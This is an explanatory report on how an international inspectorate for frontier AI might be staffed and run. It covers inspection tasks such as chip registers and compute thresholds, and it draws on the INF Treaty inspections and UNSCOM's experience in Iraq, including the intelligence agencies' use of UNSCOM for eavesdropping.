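# Designing an international inspectorate for frontier AI

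## What AI inspectors would do and who could employ them

An international inspectorate for frontier AI would check whether states are keeping an agreement about the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Its inspectors would visit data centres and laboratories, examine records and question staff. As of December 2026, no such inspectorate exists, and states have concluded no agreement for one to check. Claims about how it would work are therefore inferences, mostly from the bodies that have inspected nuclear, chemical and missile programmes since the 1950s.

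The case for inspectors starts from distrust. Some governments already require AI developers to report what their systems can do, but a United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) holds that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The problem is worse between rival states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that limits its own AI while others secretly carry on may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse any limit unless it can see that the others are keeping to it.

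Governments had made only limited progress towards such checks by late 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to open what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Experts can do both without visiting each other's data centres. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent afterwards announced an understanding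 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he said nothing about inspecting or verifying it in the remarks AsiaOne reported (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

People outside the two governments pressed for more. In July, staff from several AI companies called on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. In November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). In the same week, Chinese and Western researchers surveyed the methods the two countries might use to check each other, and judged that these vary in maturity and need more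 research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

### The tasks and the skills

Inspectors' daily work would depend on what the agreement restricted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty at the demanding end of the range. Its strictness reflects MIRI's view that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The draft sets limits on training runs in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations by a computer. States would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

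Chips are easier to find than computations, and the draft bases many of its duties on them. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. This threshold is derived from the FLOP limits. Running at half their peak speed, sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone cheating with a cluster just under the threshold could not practically complete a banned run. Each state would file a register of its clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips so that inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

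Inspectors would have less to do under a milder agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a deal under which the US and China would only have to declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Inspectors would still need chip inventories, but nobody would have to rule on which research was forbidden. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that every frontier model must pass certain safety tests before wide release. Under that rule, inspectors would do more testing.

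The tasks in the table below come from these proposals and from MIRI's *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements. The skills are inferred from what each task involves.

| What inspectors check | What they would do | Skills the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, look for tampering, watch transfers and destruction | Data-centre engineering, hardware security, stock auditing |
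| Chip production | Follow new chips from the factory through packaging and sale to installation | Semiconductor engineering, supply-chain auditing |
| What the chips are running | Read activity logs, repeat a sample of the logged work on trusted machines, compare power use and network traffic with the declared work | Operation of large AI clusters, electrical and network engineering |
| Training code and records | Compare the methods in use with an approved list, examine training data | Machine-learning research |
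| Safety tests | Run or witness the tests, confirm that the tested model is the one in use | AI evaluation, cryptography, knowledge of the danger in question, such as biology |
| Security | Audit the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that let whoever copies them run it | Computer security |
| What staff know | Interview researchers and technicians, receive reports from whistleblowers | Interviewing, languages, enough machine learning to follow the answers |

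An inspectorate could start physically inspecting data centres almost at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, though they take a great deal of labour and leave the time between visits uncovered. The same paper cites an auditing framework whose strictest level adds destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The framework's designers consider this level not yet feasible, so a regime that would defeat a determined state is a good deal further off.

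Finding out what the chips are computing is harder than counting them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after about five years of serious effort, mostly on special monitoring hardware. Baker and colleagues, who reach a similar view, describe six layers of verification. Three rely on devices in or around the chips, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. They expect cheats to find ways round the devices until research advances substantially, while the human layers need relatively little preparation. It is uncertain how well the human layers work, since an interview fails if the accomplices lie well.

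An inspectorate founded in the next few years would therefore rely heavily on human inspectors, and its staffing would change as the devices improved. Scher and colleagues likewise expect inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first, then to carry out fewer inspections once chips can securely report on themselves. The later inspectorate would still need engineers to vet and repair the equipment, but perhaps fewer people to inspect sites in person.

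The hardest inspectors to find would probably be those who can read training code. A competent technician can count chips without knowing how to train a model, but spotting an unapproved training method takes someone who follows the research closely. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier research. They see this as an advantage because a small group is easier to watch, but it also makes recruitment harder. The inspectorate would be hiring from the group it was watching and competing with employers who pay several times as much.

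### Three ways of supplying inspectors

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari distinguish three ways states have supplied inspectors, according to who employs them. In party-on-party inspection, officials of one state in the agreement inspect the territory of another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The AI equivalent would be American officials inspecting Chinese data centres and Chinese officials inspecting American ones. The second way is for the agreement to create a new organisation with its own inspectors, and the third is to delegate the job to an existing one. Both are forms of institutional inspection, in which the inspectors belong to an international secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff) and answer to it, at least formally, instead of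 to their own governments.

A database of arms control agreements at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre at Uppsala University, shows how often states have chosen each approach. It holds 99 verification mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked on the data in a two-day research sprint, and two teams published results.

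In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53% used the parties' own officials, 26% a body the treaty had set up and 21% an existing body, so about 47% used institutional inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage mutual inspection, but a treaty with many members would need hundreds of separate arrangements. They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Even in multilateral agreements, the parties' own officials were slightly more common than institutional inspectors, so the precedent for using institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty is weaker than the strong one Andersson Sundén and colleagues see.

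Institutional bodies have a larger role in challenge inspections, which follow when one party suspects another of a violation. Chennery and colleagues report that these bodies account for 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data, although they make up only 21% of all the mechanisms. States seem to have preferred an outsider for the most hostile kind of visit. But thirteen is a small number, and states may not use a right to inspect on suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to invoke formal challenges against a violator backed by a great power. An AI agreement that included the United States and China would subject the great powers themselves to inspection.

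There are other reasons to treat these figures with caution. The two teams count different numbers of agreements, 31 and 33, for the same 99 mechanisms. Each agreement contributes about three mechanisms on average, so the 99 are far from independent choices. Most importantly, the data record how often states adopted an arrangement, not how well it worked. Party-on-party inspection may dominate the bilateral cases because it was effective, or because two suspicious governments would accept nothing else. The teams also drew different advice from the same material. Chennery and colleagues would begin with government oversight of laboratories under bilateral agreements and build an international inspectorate over the longer term, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges insufficient and want a purpose-built organisation.

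### The precedents and five questions about staffing

Judging effectiveness requires individual cases, most of which come from four institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It is the standard example of delegation, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the job to an agency that already existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead created a new agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of chemical weapons and visited chemical plants since 1997.

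The other two worked only in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and ensure they were destroyed. In 1999 the Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until shortly before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The Council had imposed both commissions' powers on a defeated state. No agreement that the United States and China joined freely would grant inspectors such powers, so the Iraqi cases are more useful for deciding how to staff an inspectorate than for predicting how much access it would get.

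All four also differ from an AI inspectorate in their subject. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would therefore often have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector could establish whether a substance was present. The researchers add that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Inspection procedures would need constant revision, and an inspector's knowledge would become outdated faster than a chemist's.

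With those differences in mind, the cases test five choices that the founders of an AI inspectorate would face. One is how to recruit people who understand frontier AI, and how to keep them or replace them before their knowledge goes out of date. Another is which nationalities to recruit. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and much of the relevant talent is presumably there too, but each might refuse inspectors who are citizens of the other. States usually refuse inspectors at designation, when an organisation proposes an inspector to a state and the state accepts or rejects the person.

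The risk of espionage gives states a respectable reason to refuse inspections. Daley explains that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed under a limit might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The monitor could then also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites serve its military. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Fear of espionage was one reason they disagreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

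The remaining choices concern money and independence. International organisations are funded largely by assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that member states are obliged to pay. A large contributor can severely weaken an inspectorate by paying late or not at all, without contesting a finding. Designers also have to decide how to protect inspectors, and the head of their organisation, when a powerful government dislikes their conclusions or wants to influence them.

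Answering one of these questions can make another harder to answer. Secondment, in which a government lends an employee to an international body and often keeps paying their salary, would bring an AI inspectorate scarce experts at little cost. But the careers of these experts, and perhaps their loyalties, would lie with the governments that sent them.

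## Inspectors sent by rival states under the INF Treaty

When rival states send their own officials as inspectors, everyone knows where each inspector's loyalties lie. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty abolished all 2,692 of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States carried out 421 inspections in the first three years and the Soviet Union 207, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency.

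Most inspections were short visits. Teams of ten counted missiles and launchers or confirmed that a base had closed, and somewhat larger teams watched missiles being destroyed. But each side could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one plant in the other's country. The Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and the Soviets lived a few miles from a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. This monitoring began in July 1988 and, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), ended on 31 May 2001.

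Votkinsk needed permanent monitoring because it had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to Harahan, the most useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans could not enter the plant, so they patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked anything leaving it that was big enough to hold an SS-20. Magna did not present the same problem of telling banned missiles from permitted ones, and the United States opened it to inspection for reciprocity.

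### Building the American agency

A ten-person military task force began planning the American side a week before the treaty was signed. It had to decide which part of the government should employ the inspectors. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was an obvious candidate, but it had 188 staff and would have had to borrow people from the Defense Department for up to three years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were also uneasy about Soviet inspectors on American bases. The task force therefore recommended the Defense Department, and on 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered it to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency.

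The first 40 staff reported for work on 8 February. By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors, including 20 team chiefs, and 50 escorts to accompany Soviet visitors. It rehearsed at American missile sites from April to June, and its first teams landed in Moscow on 1 July, five and a half months after Reagan's order.

The agency could move this fast because the armed forces already employed most of the people it needed. Some officers had served in units that operated the American missiles covered by the treaty. Others had been military attachés in Moscow or had helped negotiate the treaty, and many of the sergeants were trained Russian linguists. The agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, knew he had no time for a full training programme, so he interviewed every team chief himself. "Mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment I could trust," he told Harahan. A government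 founding an AI inspectorate could probably find linguists and counterintelligence officers in the same way, but it would have far fewer serving officials who had run a large training cluster.

Early estimates put the agency's needs at up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. It had 241 staff in 1990 and 517 in 1991, when it was preparing for several other treaties. Because the agency was set up quickly, it was badly short of support staff within weeks, and people worked 60 to 70 hours a week. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, concluded that a government should identify and hire trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect. GAO also had trouble establishing what the inspections cost, partly because the accounts left out the salaries of full-time military staff.

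Most of the inspectors at Votkinsk were contractors. The task force had orders to keep the agency small, so it proposed hiring a company to run the monitoring equipment, and Hughes Technical Services won the contract. According to Harahan, Hughes could supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors, while military officers and agency civilians kept command and handled treaty questions. The Hughes contingent included civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs. The resident nurse also took 12-hour shifts watching the traffic from the plant.

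Contractors would be an attractive way to staff an AI inspectorate, since much of the expertise is in private firms. But an AI company that lent its engineers might be sending them to inspect a commercial rival, a conflict of interest that did not arise for Hughes, whose staff monitored the Votkinsk missile plant.

### Lists, objections and immunities

The treaty's inspection protocol, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, set the rules for choosing individuals. Each side submitted separate lists of aircrew, visiting inspectors and resident monitors, with up to 200 names on each. Inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them. The other side had 20 days to respond to the lists.

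A host could remove a resident monitor from the list simply by declaring the person unacceptable. For visiting inspectors and aircrew, the protocol required the host to report its agreement to each name and listed no grounds for refusing. If the host later determined that anyone on the list had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory or had ever been expelled, the sending side had to remove that person immediately. The host made this determination alone, and the protocol provided no appeal.

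The two countries narrowed these powers in START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under its protocol, a host could object to a visiting inspector only if that person had been indicted on its territory, convicted of a crime or previously expelled. It could still refuse any resident monitor it found unacceptable. The distinction makes sense if the worry was espionage, because someone who spends months beside a missile plant has more chances to spy than someone who stays for a day.

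These objections did little harm to the sending side, which could propose another inspector of the same nationality. By contrast, states have sometimes rejected an international body's inspectors because of their citizenship.

Once accepted, inspectors had much the same protection as diplomats. The host could not arrest or prosecute them, search their papers or enter their living quarters, and only their own government could waive their immunity from prosecution. The protocol also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned, even after they left the job, without their own government's permission.

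### Guarding against the other side's officials

Each host knew that the inspectors worked for its main adversary, so it could treat them all as possible spies without working out which ones were. Under the protocol, the host's escorts largely controlled inspectors' movements. Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment every time it entered the country to make sure it had no use beyond inspection, and the two sides stored it under a double lock that neither could open alone. On most visits, inspectors could not take photographs themselves, so they asked an escort to take them with an instant camera, and each side kept a print.

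The United States built counterintelligence into its agency from the start, with a deputy director chosen by the head of the FBI. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported in 1988 that the escort teams also included counterintelligence officers. At Magna, the plant's owner put up a nine-foot double fence two miles long, and all its employees received security training. Soviet inspectors could attend sports events and speak to local clubs with an escort, but they could not visit private homes. Harahan records that Lajoie told the local press escorts would make sure the inspectors did "what they have to, but no more".

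Conditions at Votkinsk were more restrictive. In a letter that Harahan reprints, Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, described 30 people confined to about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to go out, and the Soviets refused about half the time. The Soviet escorts, mostly young women, also watched covertly for signs of intelligence gathering, according to the Kirkus review of *How Not to Become a Spy*, a memoir by the American inspector Justin Lifflander. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that one of the escorts, who was supposed to monitor Lifflander for the KGB, later married him.

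It is hard to judge how well these precautions worked, since neither government had much reason to publicise successful spying by the other. They did at least keep the inspections going, but every inspection needed two staffs, one to inspect and one to watch the inspectors.

### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The most serious dispute at Votkinsk was over how much the Americans could see inside a closed railcar. The treaty let them install CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the second stage of a missile inside its canister. Without it they could measure the outside of a railcar or canister, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. The Americans declared the machine ready in early 1990. Harahan reports that Soviet officials disagreed and raised concerns about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. The tapes may have mattered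 most, because a lasting record of the inside of one of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles would have been valuable intelligence.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their capitals conferred. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking it away. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day with only a manual inspection.

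US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. American and Soviet delegations then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to do. By the end of March, the machine was scanning railcars. Lifflander (2015) recalled the episode as a rare low point.

The inspectors could record the refusal, but neither they nor any neutral body could overrule it. The treaty's commission for such questions was made up of the same two governments, so settling the dispute depended on both of them wanting to save the arrangement, as they did in 1990. An AI agreement would probably produce similar disputes, since a device that shows what a cluster is computing might also reveal how a company trains its models.

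### Two states, five states, twenty states

One strength of the model for two rivals is that neither has to trust a foreigner to be neutral. Inspectors gathered facts, and officials in their own capital decided whether the other side had complied, so each government relied on people it had chosen and could question. Another strength is that each side had its own people living under the other's rules. Harahan notes that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and that the American commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves.

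Treaties of this kind have also had unusually thorough inspection rules. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars et al., 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored highest (58.7), followed by its successor New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7). The paper attributes these high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both powers had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose and, like the other figures from the Uppsala database, do not measure how well the inspections worked.

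Other countries benefited much less from the inspections. The two sides signed each inspection report, and each kept a copy. A third state could learn only what Washington or Moscow chose to pass on, and if the two had disagreed about a violation, it would have had no independent finding to consult. That would matter for AI, because a dangerous system built in one country could harm people in many others.

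Mutual inspection quickly becomes unwieldy as members join, a difficulty that Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise. In a group of n states, each has n−1 others to inspect. Multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n−1)/2.

| States in the agreement | Inspecting pairs, n(n−1)/2 | Visits needed for each state to inspect every other once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
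| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 |

An international inspectorate could visit all twenty states once with twenty visits.

The formula gives the worst case, since states with nothing to inspect need no inspectors. If only two of the twenty had frontier AI sites, the number of pairs would fall from 190 to 37. But each of those two would still have to receive and escort teams from 19 countries, many of which would struggle to find qualified inspectors.

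Allies can reduce the number of inspection teams by pooling the work. When 22 states signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 1990, there would have been 231 pairs of states if each had inspected every other. The NATO members set up a committee to coordinate their part, according to official American testimony posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Even with pooling, a state outside the main alliances would still have to trust another state's inspectors.

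The model therefore suits an agreement between the United States and China alone, and there are already proposals to place each country's inspectors in the other's AI companies. But the two countries would have no working example to copy, because New START, the last US-Russian treaty with inspections of this kind, expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that no binding transparency rules now cover US and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

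## UNSCOM and the use of inspectors for spying

Some of the Americans who had inspected Soviet missile sites went on to inspect Iraq for the United Nations. In September 1991 Colonel Doug Englund, UNSCOM's operations officer, recruited Scott Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer who had worked under him on INF inspections. Ritter said in *Scott Ritter* (1998), an oral history interview with Sutterlin, that he took the job for three months. He stayed almost seven years, resigned in August 1998, and later accused the United States of taking over the commission's intelligence work.

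UNSCOM's inspectors were supposed to serve only the UN, unlike INF inspectors, who openly served their own governments. But the United Nations (2000) later acknowledged that the commission had relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments.

### A small staff and borrowed experts

UNSCOM had two executive chairmen, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus until mid-1997 and then the Australian diplomat Richard Butler. Twenty other commissioners, each from a different country, met about twice a year. Ritter, who considered these meetings a nuisance, told Sutterlin that the commissioners had no real say in operations.

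UNSCOM had a small permanent staff, which the United Nations counted in 1997 as about 120 people in New York, Bahrain and Baghdad, plus some 45 aircrew. For each mission, UNSCOM borrowed specialists from governments and flew them to Bahrain, where they signed papers binding them to the UN and trained together before entering Iraq. By the end of April 1997, more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams, including the nuclear teams that the IAEA organised with UNSCOM's help.

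The inspectors' nationalities are harder to establish. A British minister told Parliament in November 1997 that her government had no list of them, according to Hansard (1997). Britain was clearly one of the largest suppliers of staff, as Hansard (1999) records that about 220 people from its defence ministry had served with UNSCOM since 1991. Americans held several senior posts, including deputy chairman, which Charles Duelfer held under both Ekéus and Butler. Ritter's closest partner was Nikita Smidovich, a Russian who often led the inspections that Ritter planned.

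Iraq complained that Americans dominated the commission, and in November 1997 it expelled those in Baghdad. They made up six of more than 100 inspectors, according to IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997). Butler called the complaint "distasteful and wrong", and he was right that Americans were few. But the United States gained much more influence from what it lent the commission than from the number of American inspectors.

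UNSCOM received no assessed contributions. Iraq was supposed to pay for it, but until Iraq resumed oil exports in December 1996 the commission relied mainly on frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary gifts. Ekéus travelled to the Gulf states and elsewhere to ask for money, which Ritter said the staff called "Operation Tin Cup". By the end of 1996 UNSCOM had spent nearly $120 million in cash. The United Nations put UNSCOM's later running costs at $25–30 million a year. It valued the aircraft, equipment and experts that governments provided at about twice the commission's cash spending, which would make them roughly two-thirds of its total resources.

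The most important loan was an American U-2 spy plane, which began flying over Iraq in August 1991. UNSCOM chose the targets, but it sent its requests through the US State Department, and American analysts in Washington examined the film first. Ritter told Sutterlin that the United States paid for all the flights and that its support was worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also ran a secure briefing centre in Bahrain, named Gateway after the staging posts that American INF teams had used. At first only Americans could see the satellite images there. Ritter said the restriction ended after UNSCOM's staff threatened to do without Gateway.

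By borrowing staff, UNSCOM got experts it could not have trained in time. Ritter pointed out in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that the UN had no photographic interpretation centre, and that the professionals who interpreted U-2 photographs worked for intelligence agencies. But a body that borrows this much finds it hard to refuse its main lenders, and UNSCOM could not have replaced the U-2 on its budget of $30 million a year.

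### The interception UNSCOM ran itself

UNSCOM's founders had expected Iraq to declare its weapons and let inspectors check the declaration. Iraq hid much of its arsenal instead, and UNSCOM gradually built an intelligence operation to find it. By 1995 Ritter was dissatisfied with American analysis of the U-2 film because the analysts concentrated on fixed sites, while he was looking for material that Iraq kept moving. With Ekéus's approval and Washington's permission, he took the film to Israel, whose analysts had more experience finding mobile targets.

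In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and described how much the inspectors had missed. He had commanded the Special Security Organization, which both guarded Saddam and hid the weapons. This overlap caused much of the later trouble, because a recording that helped inspectors find a missile part could also help a foreign government find Saddam.

Early press reports often ran together three separate eavesdropping operations. The table sets out how journalists and officials described them.

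| Operation | Period | Who controlled the recordings | What UNSCOM's leaders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanners that inspectors carried | 1996–97 | UNSCOM, which depended on foreign agencies to decode them | They approved it |
| Automated listening equipment | From March 1998 | The United States | They knew of it, but saw only what Washington passed on |
| Antennas hidden in UNSCOM's camera system | From 1996 | The United States | Reportedly nothing |

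A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes how UNSCOM used scanners to intercept Iraqi radio traffic. Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders, and Ekéus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried them around Iraq and recorded the security forces' coded radio traffic, including warnings to weapons sites that a team was on its way. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings, so it sent them to Israel, Britain and the United States. The transcripts came back after the inspections were over, but the inspectors did learn from the recordings how Iraq hid things.

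Ekéus never denied approving the scanners. When Frontline asked whether he had run an international intelligence operation, he said he preferred to call it "information gathering". He told the Post that in early 1997 he had warned Security Council members that tracking weapons might also produce information about Saddam.

The clearest contemporary evidence is a memo that Ekéus gave the CIA director in September 1996. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* quotes him complaining that the commission had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and had seen none of the data. The Post's later article credited Israel with supplying complete transcripts, and neither article explains why the accounts differ. The memo at least shows that an American agency was withholding material from UNSCOM well before the 1998 takeover.

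Ritter also said that nine CIA covert operatives served on an inspection team in June 1996, when the CIA was backing a coup against Saddam. The team was inspecting sites of the Special Republican Guard, the force the plotters hoped to draw support from. Ritter told Frontline that the nine did useful work for UNSCOM and that he had no direct evidence that they had helped the plotters. An Iraqi official had warned him that the plotters were using his team, and he had rejected the idea.

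### The American takeover

In March 1998 the United States replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA). Within days of the first press reports in January 1999, the Clinton administration confirmed installing such equipment. Its officials said that UNSCOM had asked for it and that UN resolutions called on states to help the commission, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

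People gave three different explanations for why the Americans took over, and all could be partly true. US officials told the Post that Ekéus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq found the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the results. Officials told Time that the British had tired of listening to thousands of hours of tape, 99% of it useless.

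The press accounts also conflict on who installed the equipment and what it was. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) noted that the New York Times had reported a single CIA spy, Time had reported several military intelligence agents planting bugs around Baghdad, and the Wall Street Journal had reported one NSA device. Time's sources said the inspectors took the bugs out in their baggage in December 1998, while the Post saw signs that the monitoring had continued. Most of these details came from unnamed officials, some of whom were defending their agencies, so the details are much less certain than the operation itself.

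The reports agree more closely on who saw the results. Washington let only Butler and Duelfer see the intercepts, and it sent partial transcripts, whereas Israel had sent complete ones. US officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM could not check this, and its staff became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and see the raw material. Officials conceded that they had withheld other information, including some that might have helped to destabilise Saddam, but said it had little value.

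The US government excluded Ritter from the operation he had started. US officials cited his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Ritter maintained that his superiors and the US government had approved everything he did there. He was by then a full-time UN employee and the operation was UNSCOM's own, yet the US decided whether he could be trusted to take part.

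According to Ritter, the Americans also insisted that the equipment's operator hold an American security clearance, and an Australian specialist took over the job in July 1998. The specialist soon told Ritter that he was collecting a very large amount of data, had heard nothing back about whether it was useful, and doubted that the work fell within UNSCOM's mandate. Only Ritter's account of this conversation is public.

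Butler denied throughout that he had helped the United States to spy. "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" he said, according to RFE/RL's *U.S., UN Deny New Spying Charges* (1999). In July 1999 he told Scoblic in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (1999) that he had turned down some proposed operations and that UNSCOM had used less intelligence help in 1998 than in the two years before. That may be true of the operations he approved, but it is hard to reconcile with the Australian's description of the volume, unless much of what the equipment collected never reached Butler.

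Kofi Annan's position is the hardest to establish. On 6 January 1999 Gellman reported, citing unnamed confidants of the UN secretary-general, that Annan was convinced Washington had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that his office had no evidence of any kind, only rumours, and that Butler had denied the charge (the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999)). The spokesman softened this statement a day later, according to Crossette's *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (1999). American officials accused Annan's staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler. Annan had no authority over UNSCOM's operations, because it answered to the Security Council.

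### The hidden antennas

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported a more damaging operation. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons plants, and inspectors had to drive to each one to change the tapes. The United States offered to build radio relays that would send the pictures straight to Baghdad. The technicians who installed them in 1996 worked for American intelligence and hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Gellman, who reported the story, compared the relays to a Trojan horse in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) and said that most of the intelligence collected had nothing to do with banned weapons.

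According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Americans ran this operation without UNSCOM's knowledge and gathered information outside UNSCOM's mandate, unlike in the operation Washington had already confirmed. The Post attributed its account to government employees and documents. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post also reported that two more of the technicians the United States had lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

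The White House did not fully confirm or deny the story. A spokesman, David Leavy, told reporters that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether it had withheld information from the commission. Annan, Butler and Ekéus all said they had known nothing about the operation. Ekéus told Frontline that whoever ordered it had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler told Scoblic that people had "credibly argued" that the Americans might have added an extra circuit, but that he could not know what others had done in secret.

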